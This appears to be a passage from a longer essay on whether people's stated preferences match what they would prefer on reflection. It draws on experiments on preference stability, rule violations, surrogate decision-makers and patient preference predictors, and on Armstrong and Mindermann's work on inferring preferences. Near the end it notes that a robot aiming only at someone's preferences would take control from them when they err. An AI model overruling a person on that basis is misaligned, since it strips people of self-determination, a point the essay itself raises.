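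Volandes and colleagues suggest that stable preferences reflect patients' values more accurately. This assumes that the film helped viewers understand the illness better, but it might instead have left them with a lasting feeling of horror. The film shows dementia from the outside, and viewers who imagine being the woman in it may imagine still having their current tastes and ambitions, though she may have lost hers. A film of another patient enjoying music might have led viewers to settle just as firmly on a different answer. The researchers themselves warn that a video can favour a particular point of view. An answer can be stable because of how it was first formed, as with the arbitrary prices people put on wine.

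The viewers' answers still seem the better guide, because the viewers had heard everything the listeners heard and understood it better. Nothing suggests that the listeners knew something the viewers had forgotten. But this conclusion comes from comparing one film with a description, and a fuller picture of life with dementia could reverse it.

People who are already ill also respond to such films. The review *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* includes a 2016 trial by El-Jawahri and colleagues with 246 hospital patients who had advanced heart failure. Of those who received a six-minute film, a checklist and a description, 68 per cent would forgo resuscitation, compared with 35 per cent of those who received only the description. These patients already had the illness they were making choices about, so their ignorance can't have come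 only from never having thought about the illness.

When people are not shown a film, their wishes about life-sustaining treatment are moderately stable. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), a review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues, found that more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same in 17 of 24 studies. The listeners in Boston, 71 per cent of whom kept their answer, were therefore fairly typical. The review also found that preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill people than among older adults without a serious illness, and that wishes to refuse treatment were more stable than wishes to receive it. Someone who gives the same answer twice may have thought hard about it or may simply not have reconsidered it.

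### Breaking a rule one accepts

The film gave people information about the world, but experimenters can also change people's answers by showing them something about their own choices. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that he had once reversed a preference after seeing that it broke a principle he accepted, and that he regarded the change as correcting an error. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people also see such choices as mistakes.

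One of their examples involves three lotteries:

- Black: a 20 per cent chance of $10
- Grey: a 40 per cent chance of $6
- White: a 20 per cent chance of $7

Suppose a woman picks black when offered black, grey and white, but picks grey when offered only black and grey. White is a worse version of black, so its presence seems irrelevant to her choice. Her choices break a rule called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which someone who picks an option from a set of three should also pick it from any pair that contains it.

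The experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates. They first decided, for each of six such rules stated in general terms, whether the experimenters should apply it on their behalf or let them choose for themselves. Real money depended on these decisions. Between 82 and 90 per cent accepted each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, to check that people weren't agreeing with everything, and on average 11 per cent accepted those. The participants then chose between lotteries in 33 questions designed to tempt them into breaking the rules.

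Finally, the experimenters showed people each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. People could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or change neither. In 47 per cent of the 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule. They gave up the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict in place in 37 per cent.

These results support premise 4 more directly than Fred's case does, because the participants were not missing any fact about the outside world. They had both the rule and their lottery preferences in mind, but did not notice the conflict until the experimenters put the two side by side. Accepting a rule also didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance.

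Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the revised choices as closer to what people want, because people made them with strictly more information. But people may also revise a choice to look consistent or to satisfy an experimenter. The opposite rules help to test this. When people's choices conflicted with an opposite rule, they gave up the rule more often (35 per cent) than they changed their choices to fit it (20 per cent), so in the laboratory they did not defer to whatever rule was on the screen.

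A larger online experiment, with 500 people and only one main rule, had a different result. Under that rule, *independence*, someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. When people's choices conflicted with the rule, they changed them to fit it 31 per cent of the time. They changed choices that conflicted with the opposite rule at the same rate. People who scored below average on a test of whether they check their first impressions were twice as likely to change their choices as to give up independence, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If further reflection makes people think more like the high scorers, it may not lead them to accept the rule.

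Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data and repeated part of the experiment. They tested each rule separately and accounted for many of the conflicts coming from the same people. People were reliably more willing to correct their choices for a rule than for its opposite with only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). For one of the other four, a rule about choosing consistently, there may be too little data to tell. People corrected 79 per cent of their violations of it, but so few had accepted its opposite that the comparison means little.

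The new experiment, with 451 people online, tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. People who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations by changing their choices, compared with 71 per cent in the original laboratory data. The figure for the opposite rule was 7 per cent. The effect is therefore real but much smaller than in the laboratory, perhaps partly because people pay less attention online. About half the participants had accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many did not understand what they were agreeing to.

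### Having a reason to break the rule

People might also keep a choice that breaks a rule because they have a reason for it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the rules look too attractive by placing them beside absurd ones and by hiding the reasons someone might have to break them. They left out the absurd rules and used lotteries in which one such reason, the wish to avoid regret, is easy to see. In this example, a random draw decides which column applies:

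| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of €30. Lottery 1 also gives a 42 per cent chance of €9, compared with 38 per cent for lottery 2, so lottery 1 is better by a rule called *dominance*. But someone who picks lottery 1 may land in the last column and get nothing, knowing that lottery 2 would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries at lower stakes, 42 per cent of people picked lottery 2.

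Herweg and colleagues then let people reconsider all the choices related to a rule, whether or not they had broken it. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and following the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. By this test, about 70 per cent of the clear cases were intentional. Dominance was the only one of the four rules without a clear majority of intentional violations, so seeing the possible regret did not lead most people to defend a choice like lottery 2.

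Herweg and colleagues also describe experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, who confronted people with arguments against their own choices. Many kept their choices. These findings conflict less with Nielsen and Rehbeck's than they seem to, because the experiments gave people different things to consider. A person might see only that a choice breaks an attractive rule, or might also see what they could regret. The extrapolated preference should take account of both, which favours the newer design. However, a display that draws attention to regret may exaggerate how much people would care about it at a calmer moment.

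### Reconsidering a retirement plan

In the lottery experiments, people had one chance to revise a choice, and nobody checked later whether they stood by it. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave people several chances. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between imaginary retirement investments, and 237 of them came back for a second session two to four weeks later.

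Many questions presented the same choice in two ways. For example, a 50 per cent chance of a 50 per cent chance of a large income is a 25 per cent chance of that income. Among the students who attended both sessions, 26 per cent chose differently when a two-stage gamble was restated as a single-stage one. The researchers showed students such pairs of answers on one screen, asked whether it made sense to choose the same thing in both, and let them change either answer, both or neither.

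Students revised conflicting answers 46 per cent of the time. When offered the chance to revise answers that already agreed, they did so only 1.9 per cent of the time, so the offer alone did not make them switch. But they may have taken the sight of two different answers as a hint that something was wrong.

Over the two sessions, students' conflicts fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible. Their circular rankings, which break transitivity, fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent of those possible. One kind of inconsistency did not decline. It concerned whether an outcome the person might have had, but could no longer get, should affect the choice. Like regret, this seems to matter to some people even after reflection.

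Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that students became more or less cautious overall, although their estimates were imprecise. The random variation in the students' answers fell by an estimated 70 per cent. If this is right, the students' first answers were scattered around their later ones with no consistent bias, so a student who averaged several first answers might have come close to the reconsidered preference without any help. But in their calculation, Benjamin and colleagues assume that people's true preferences obey the standard theory of rational choice and count every departure as error, which is part of what is in dispute.

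Removing a conflict among a person's preferences doesn't determine what they would prefer on reflection. A student can make a circular ranking of three plans consistent by reversing any one of the comparisons, and each reversal may put a different plan at the top.

Benjamin and colleagues assume that their students' revised choices are closer to those the students would make with full deliberation and no errors. But a little more thought might move someone away from what they would conclude after a great deal. The researchers compare this possibility to a known result in economics, that fixing one of several problems in a market can make matters worse. They saw no sign of such reversals within a session, but experiments on a different kind of reflection suggest that they can happen.

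### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

In 1991, Jonathan Schooler and Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author on the stocking study, asked 49 students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at an average of 0.55 among students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 among those who had. In a second experiment, students' choices of college courses agreed less with expert opinion if they had analysed their reasons.

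The conclusion that analysis made the students' ratings worse depends on assuming that they would agree with the experts on reflection. This is doubtful for jam, because a student may like it sweeter than the experts do, and learning more might not change that.

A 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues used a better standard, the students' own later opinion. Students chose an art print or a humorous poster to take home. Those who had first described their reasons for liking or disliking the posters chose humorous ones more often, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson and colleagues think people fix on reasons that are easy to put into words, and it is easier to explain why a joke is funny than why a painting of water lilies is pleasant to live with. In their account, people's preferences follow the reasons they have given for a while, and then the original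 feeling returns.

For these students, the answer they would have given without analysis was probably closer to what they would prefer on reflection. This assumes that satisfaction after three weeks is what matters in a poster, which seems fair, since people hang posters to enjoy looking at them. Even if students just got tired of the jokes, those who went by their feelings were less likely to choose a poster they would tire of. The studies were small, though, and tested only a few minutes of explaining one's tastes. They do not show that people should avoid thinking about decisions that depend more on facts and arithmetic, such as how to invest for retirement.

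The students had thought more without reasoning better, so the result doesn't count against premise 1, which requires both. But a person who chooses how to reflect, as Yudkowsky's definition allows, must also decide when to trust a feeling. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. A person who wants to choose pictures by feeling and a pension by calculation can reasonably judge the two choices by different standards.

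### Answers that change without new information

If people's answers change even when nobody tells them anything new, some of the changes in these experiments may have nothing to do with learning. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied how often this happens, because developers may train AI systems on moral choices that people later reverse. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many children the patient had, how long they had waited and how much alcohol they had drunk before falling ill.

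The results come from 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. People chose the patient they picked less often between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when almost every feature favoured the same patient.

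Anyone who is slightly unsure is likely to change some answers even if their inclination stays the same. Suppose a woman has a fixed 90 per cent chance of choosing patient A each time. The chance that she gives different answers on two occasions is (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9), or 18 per cent, whether the occasions are a minute or a year apart. If she had chosen A every time in the first week and B every time in the second, a change of mind would be a much better explanation than chance.

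Keswani and colleagues found signs of change as well as noise. They used each session's answers to build a statistical model of how the person decided, and models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Many people also came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out which features mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the descriptions properly. Their later answers deserve more weight in the first case, and their earlier answers in the second. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to know people's reasons. Asking people for their reasons may be useful, since people who chose between homes could say quite accurately how much each attribute had affected their choices.

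The study also affects how to interpret the dementia trial, in which 29 per cent of listeners changed their answer within six weeks. These listeners had not necessarily learned anything or reflected further, and many may have been unsure both times. That would make their first answer a weaker guide to their extrapolated preference without making their second answer a better one.

### Telling beforehand which answers will change

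The kidney study gives the best evidence that people might sometimes know which of their answers are likely to change. Keswani and colleagues used each person's answers to the other pairs of patients to estimate how close the choice between a repeated pair was for that person, and people changed their answers more often when the choice was close. People who took longer to answer were also somewhat less consistent. A person can notice that they are hesitating, or that there is much to say for both patients, and take this as a warning that their answer might change.

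People can also notice how little they know. Before hearing the description of dementia, participants in the trial answered only about two of the five basic questions correctly. Trying to answer such questions honestly would have given anyone a reason to distrust their opinion about treatment. Yet only three of the 106 listeners couldn't choose a kind of care, even though the film would have changed the answers of about one in five. The researchers didn't ask how confident people were, so some of the others may have chosen despite having doubts.

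Other errors seem to go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. Most people who broke a rule they had accepted didn't realize it, because the conflict was between their answers to separate questions. A person could find some of these conflicts alone by writing down several choices and comparing them. They would still be using facts about their own mind, but would need memory and logic as well as introspection.

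People may also think they have reflected more than they have. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to write about a large decision, such as whether to have children or buy a house. A computer program introduced the topic and encouraged detail but offered no ideas. The researchers measured how many kinds of consideration people wrote about and how fully they developed them. Participants rated their reflections as broader and deeper than these measures indicated. People don't write down everything they think, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But someone who wrongly believes they have fully considered a decision has little reason to expect further thought to change their mind.

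Premise 4 therefore holds best for conflicts a person has not looked for and considerations they have not thought of. When a choice is close or the person knows little, they can often tell that their answer is unreliable, but not what they would prefer instead. Fred is in this position when he notices that he is guessing.

It is less certain how far the results apply to longer reflection. The people in these experiments reflected for minutes or a few hours, and none of the studies followed them for more than a few weeks. Most of the changes were short-distance, in Yudkowsky's sense, because people made them as soon as they saw a film or noticed a conflict. If two minutes of film can change one answer in five, it would be surprising if years of experience changed none. The studies therefore support the claim that present and extrapolated preferences often differ, but they provide much less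 evidence about what the extrapolated preferences are. A woman who spent ten years nursing people with dementia would learn far more than the film's viewers did, but the work would also change her, and she might end up wanting the care she now rejects.

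## How much evidence a self-report gives

Someone who knows their answer might change with more thought still has to decide how much to trust it now. The answer's likelihood ratio measures how strongly it supports one hypothesis about what they would prefer on reflection over another.

This reasoning treats what a person would prefer on reflection as a fact that nobody knows for certain, as LessWrong's article on extrapolated volition does. If different acceptable ways of reflecting would lead the person to different answers, one can instead estimate the probability that most of those ways lead to a particular answer.

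### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, Ana is deciding whether to move abroad. Before hearing her view, a friend puts the chance that she would prefer on reflection to move at 50 per cent. Ana then says that she wants to move. The friend thinks the probability that she would say this is 0.8 if she would prefer the move on reflection and 0.3 if she would not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7.

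Imagine 100 people in Ana's position. Fifty would prefer on reflection to move, and 40 of them say they want to. The other 50 would not, but 15 of them also say they want to. So 40 of the 55 people who say yes, about 73 per cent, would prefer on reflection to move. If Ana had said no, the figure would have been about 22 per cent, because only 10 of the 45 people who say no would prefer on reflection to move.

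Ana also notices that she feels relieved when she thinks about leaving. Suppose the probability that she would feel this relief is 0.7 if she would prefer the move on reflection and 0.4 if she would not, regardless of what she says. Of the 40 people whose yes is right, 28 feel relief, and of the 15 whose yes is wrong, 6 do. The friend's estimate rises to 28 out of 34, or about 82 per cent.

The second step is justified only if the relief gives the friend evidence that the statement did not. Perhaps Ana has just quarrelled with her boss, and the same passing mood makes her feel relieved and say that she wants to go. Then all 55 people who say yes also feel relief, and the estimate stays at 73 per cent. If the mood explains only part of the relief, the right figure is between 73 per cent and the second step's estimate. Ana may not be able to tell how much the mood explains, but she can ask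 herself again when it has passed.

Her statement is much weaker evidence if she can't picture the life she is choosing. Suppose she is thinking of joining a silent religious community in another country. The probability that she says she wants to join is 0.6 if she would prefer it on reflection and 0.55 if she would not. Her statement alone then raises the probability that she would prefer it on reflection from 50 to only about 52 per cent, even if she is just as sincere as before.

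The starting estimate matters too. If the friend had thought that only 20 people in 100 would prefer on reflection to move, 16 of those 20 would say yes, and so would 24 of the other 80. The ratio would still be 2.7, but only 16 of the 40 people who said yes, or 40 per cent, would prefer on reflection to move.

### Giving the same answer again

Ana's consistency over the years may impress her friends, but a consistent answer is not always evidence of what she would prefer on reflection. Suppose she grew up in a family that admired emigrants, and would say nine times in ten that she wants to move, whatever she would prefer on reflection. Her answers would be quite stable, but the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so her statement should not change the friend's estimate at all.

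Repeated answers also don't add up as separate pieces of evidence would. If Ana said yes every week for ten weeks, and the friend counted each yes separately with the original ratio of 2.7, the combined ratio would be more than 18,000. That is far too high, because whatever led her to say yes in the first week probably led her to say it in the other nine. A change in her answer is more informative than a repetition. If she says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday without having learned anything, at least one of her answers must be wrong about her extrapolated preference, if she has a definite one.

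A method has *reliability* if its results are consistent, and *validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) find that choices between imaginary gambles have poor reliability and validity as a measure of people's attitudes to risk, which an AI system would need to know if it made decisions for them. People's answers vary with the method, and they are much more cautious when selling lotteries than when buying them. In an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people became more cautious as the stakes rose if the money was real, but not if it was imaginary.

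A broader question worked better in a survey of about 22,000 Germans, where asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall attitude. Such research is about present preferences, but it suggests that how much evidence Ana's statement gives depends on the question she was answering. Her answer to "Would you take a job in Lisbon if one came up?" may be a poor guide even to what she would do when the contract arrived.

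### Where the numbers could come from

To measure the probabilities in Ana's example, researchers would have to ask many people what they want, find out what each would prefer on reflection, and compare the two. They would have to use a substitute for the reflective preference, such as what people say after learning more or several years after the decision. Ana can also look back at her own decisions, but she will learn more about the things she said she wanted and then did than about the things she turned down, because she never found out what those were like.

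Better records would not remove the whole difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They describe the person as having a reward function, R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns R into behaviour, π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows π and has to work out p and R.

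Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. One can also build a rival to any explanation that fits by reversing its reward function and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation predicts the same behaviour. A man who eats breakfast every day may like breakfast and do what he likes, or he may hate breakfast and do what he hates.

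Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably identify the man's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and reversing both parts of an explanation makes the program hardly any longer. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd, such as that the man has no preferences and just happens to behave as he does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without proving it, that a sensible account of a person is probably much longer, because it would have to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what the person will pay for wine, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate.

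A statement is a kind of behaviour, so the result applies to Ana's. Suppose there is some chance that she is a contrarian, who says yes with probability 0.3 if she would prefer the move on reflection and 0.8 if she would not. If the friend puts that chance at 10 per cent, the overall probabilities are:

- Ana says yes if she would prefer the move: (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.75
- Ana says yes if she would not: (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.35

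The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.1, and Ana's statement raises the friend's estimate to 68 per cent instead of 73. If the friend thought it equally likely that she was a contrarian, the ratio would be 1. The friend can't establish the right figure from anything Ana does without some assumption about how her behaviour relates to what she wants.

Hardly anyone would take the contrarian seriously, and the proof gives no reason to. If the proof were a reason to disregard Ana's statement, it would also be a reason to doubt that people who run out of burning buildings want to live. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people judge one another using shared "normative assumptions" about which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake. These assumptions seem reasonable, but people can't have learned them from behaviour alone.

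The result matters more when people make different but sensible assumptions. If Ana says she wants to stay because she can't bear to leave her elderly mother, her friend might think guilt is distorting her judgment, while her aunt might think Ana is showing how much she values her mother. They could watch her for another ten years and still disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, so asking Ana which of her feelings are mistakes may not give a lasting answer either.

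Introspection may still help, because it can reveal how a person reached a decision as well as what the decision was. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who sees only the call can't tell which, but someone who could inspect her reasoning might find a calculation about cards or a judgment about Bob.

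Armstrong and Mindermann point out that inspecting a mind helps only if its parts mean what they seem to mean, and the same is true of introspection. For example, Ana may notice a pang whenever she thinks of her mother and still not know whether to call it guilt or love.

To infer people's preferences from their actions, researchers assume that people make certain kinds of mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a computer model that allows for false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue the near future. It estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their actions. Even with these assumptions, a few actions often fit several sets of preferences.

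*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that wrongly treating people as rational can lead to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour and keeping one's starting estimate. If Ana agrees with whoever is asking, a friend who trusts her yes will move from 50 to 73 per cent for no good reason. The paper also argues that irrationality, when correctly understood, gives extra information about what people want. Suppose Ana dreads change, and would say yes with probability 0.5 if she would prefer the move on reflection but only 0.1 if she would not. She would say no too often, but a yes would be five times as likely if she would prefer the move than if she would not, so hearing one would raise the estimate from 50 to 83 per cent.

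### What relatives can predict

Doctors often have to ask a patient's family what the patient would have wanted. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations. Their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment wishes with them.

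The finding about discussion may not hold everywhere. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median agreement of 71 per cent and includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, on older people and their partners, is more pessimistic about the research and suggests that such discussions may only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

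The percentage of correct answers is also a poor measure of how much evidence a surrogate provides. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) asked 200 emergency patients and the people they named as surrogates about four imaginary strokes. The likelihood ratios below, calculated from their counts, show how strongly a surrogate's yes indicated that the patient also said yes.

| Option offered | Agreement | Surrogate says yes when patient says yes | Surrogate says yes when patient says no | Likelihood ratio |
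|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment | 96% | 98% | 80% | 1.2 |
| A procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug | 87% | 11% | 5% | 2.1 |
| A trial with fixed odds of each treatment | 74% | 21% | 11% | 1.8 |
| A trial that shifts towards the better treatment | 49% | 49% | 51% | 1.0 |

Agreement was highest for the drug because almost everyone wanted it. Only five patients refused it, and four of their surrogates accepted it, so a surrogate's acceptance was hardly any evidence about the individual patient's choice. The small numbers make the first two ratios very imprecise. For the last trial, the surrogates did no better than chance, yet their average certainty that the patient had made the same choice was 7.5 out of 10.

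These studies treat the patient's own answer as correct, so they can't show who is better at predicting what the patient would prefer on reflection. A daughter who remembers how her father reacted to his brother's long illness might predict his answer wrongly but be right about what he would want after thinking it over. Patients' answers also change, as many did in the dementia trial, so a surrogate who predicted every first answer correctly would have been wrong about the later answers that differed.

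### Predictions from data

Information about people in general can be as useful as knowing the patient for predicting what treatment the patient would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. Both figures are probably higher than they would be in general, because the comparison included many of the easier situations.

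Such surveys can provide a starting estimate. In one that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose a wife says her husband would want to be kept alive, and that surrogates are right 68 per cent of the time whichever answer the patient would give. Out of 100 patients, 17 would want treatment and have a surrogate who says so, while 24 would not want it but have a surrogate who says they would. The wife's statement therefore raises the chance that her husband would want treatment from 25 to only 41 per cent. If she is unusually well informed, perhaps because he told her his wishes last month, her statement should count for much more.

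Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed statistical predictor in 2014. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would use large surveys to link treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion, and to people's attitudes and experiences. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes a common objection that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values rather than what people of the same age or race tend to choose.

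Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing to train a language model on material about the individual, such as emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and choices in specially designed experiments. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to decide, and how certain they would be.

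Critics replied that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody demands this of relatives. A son who correctly reports what his mother said last week respects her wishes even if he doesn't understand them. The reply is convincing about evidence, since a prediction can be accurate even if the predictor doesn't understand it. Earp and colleagues are more concerned that doctors will give a model's predictions too much weight, because language models can sound equally confident whether or not a prediction is well founded.

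In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues report that two of the critics have since built an early version of such a predictor, using somewhat different methods. It was up to 70.6 per cent accurate, about as good as relatives or slightly better. Nobody can check a prediction directly for a patient who never recovers, and if the patient does recover, the illness may have changed what they want. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest testing predictors on healthy people's answers to imaginary situations, and on patients shortly before they lose the ability to decide.

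A model that passed these tests would be good at predicting what people say. If it had learned mainly from Ana's emails, its prediction that she wants to move would add little evidence beyond her saying so, because the same moods and false beliefs may have shaped both. It could add something if it found a pattern she had forgotten, such as writing enthusiastically about leaving every February for eight years and losing interest every May.

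### Evidence and the right to decide

Knowing what someone would prefer doesn't tell us who should act on it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what patients who can't decide for themselves would have chosen from the ethical question of whether doctors should therefore do it. People can also care about how others reach a decision, whatever the outcome. A patient might accept his wife guessing wrongly but object to a computer guessing correctly from his old social media posts.

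*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one supported the use of predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. Patients may care less about surrogates having that role. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8 per cent still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

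Evidence about people's preferences can seem to justify taking decisions away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot whose only aim was to satisfy a person's preferences would take control from that person if they pursued those preferences irrationally. They add that their mathematics does not yet represent self-determination. If self-determination is left out, any mistake Ana makes in pursuing what she wants is a reason to overrule her.

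Yudkowsky's rule for friends limits them to conclusions that the other person would readily accept. If someone asks for orange juice and there is only lemonade in the fridge, a friend can reasonably bring the lemonade. If Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, a friend who knows it is in box B could tell him, open both boxes, hand him B or secretly move the diamond into A. All four would get Fred the diamond, but only the first two let him use the information himself. Yudkowsky also distrusts any politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's volition while Fred protests.

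Yudkowsky allows exceptions to the rule, such as parents and their children, and he does not think it suits every kind of helper. He imagines giving Fred a genie that would warn him about a dangerous wish but grant it if he insisted. If the wish killed Fred, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between giving him the genie and shooting him. This seems right when the helper is very powerful and the harm is certain and irreversible, but those conditions don't hold for a brother with an opinion about emigration.

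Suppose Ana's brother thinks there is an 82 per cent chance that she would prefer, on reflection, to move. She listens to all his reasons and decides to stay. Her decision is evidence of what she would prefer on reflection, and probably better evidence than her first reaction, because she has now heard the case for moving. He should lower his estimate. Even if it remains above 50 per cent, he has no right to give notice on her flat, though he can tell her what he thinks she has overlooked.
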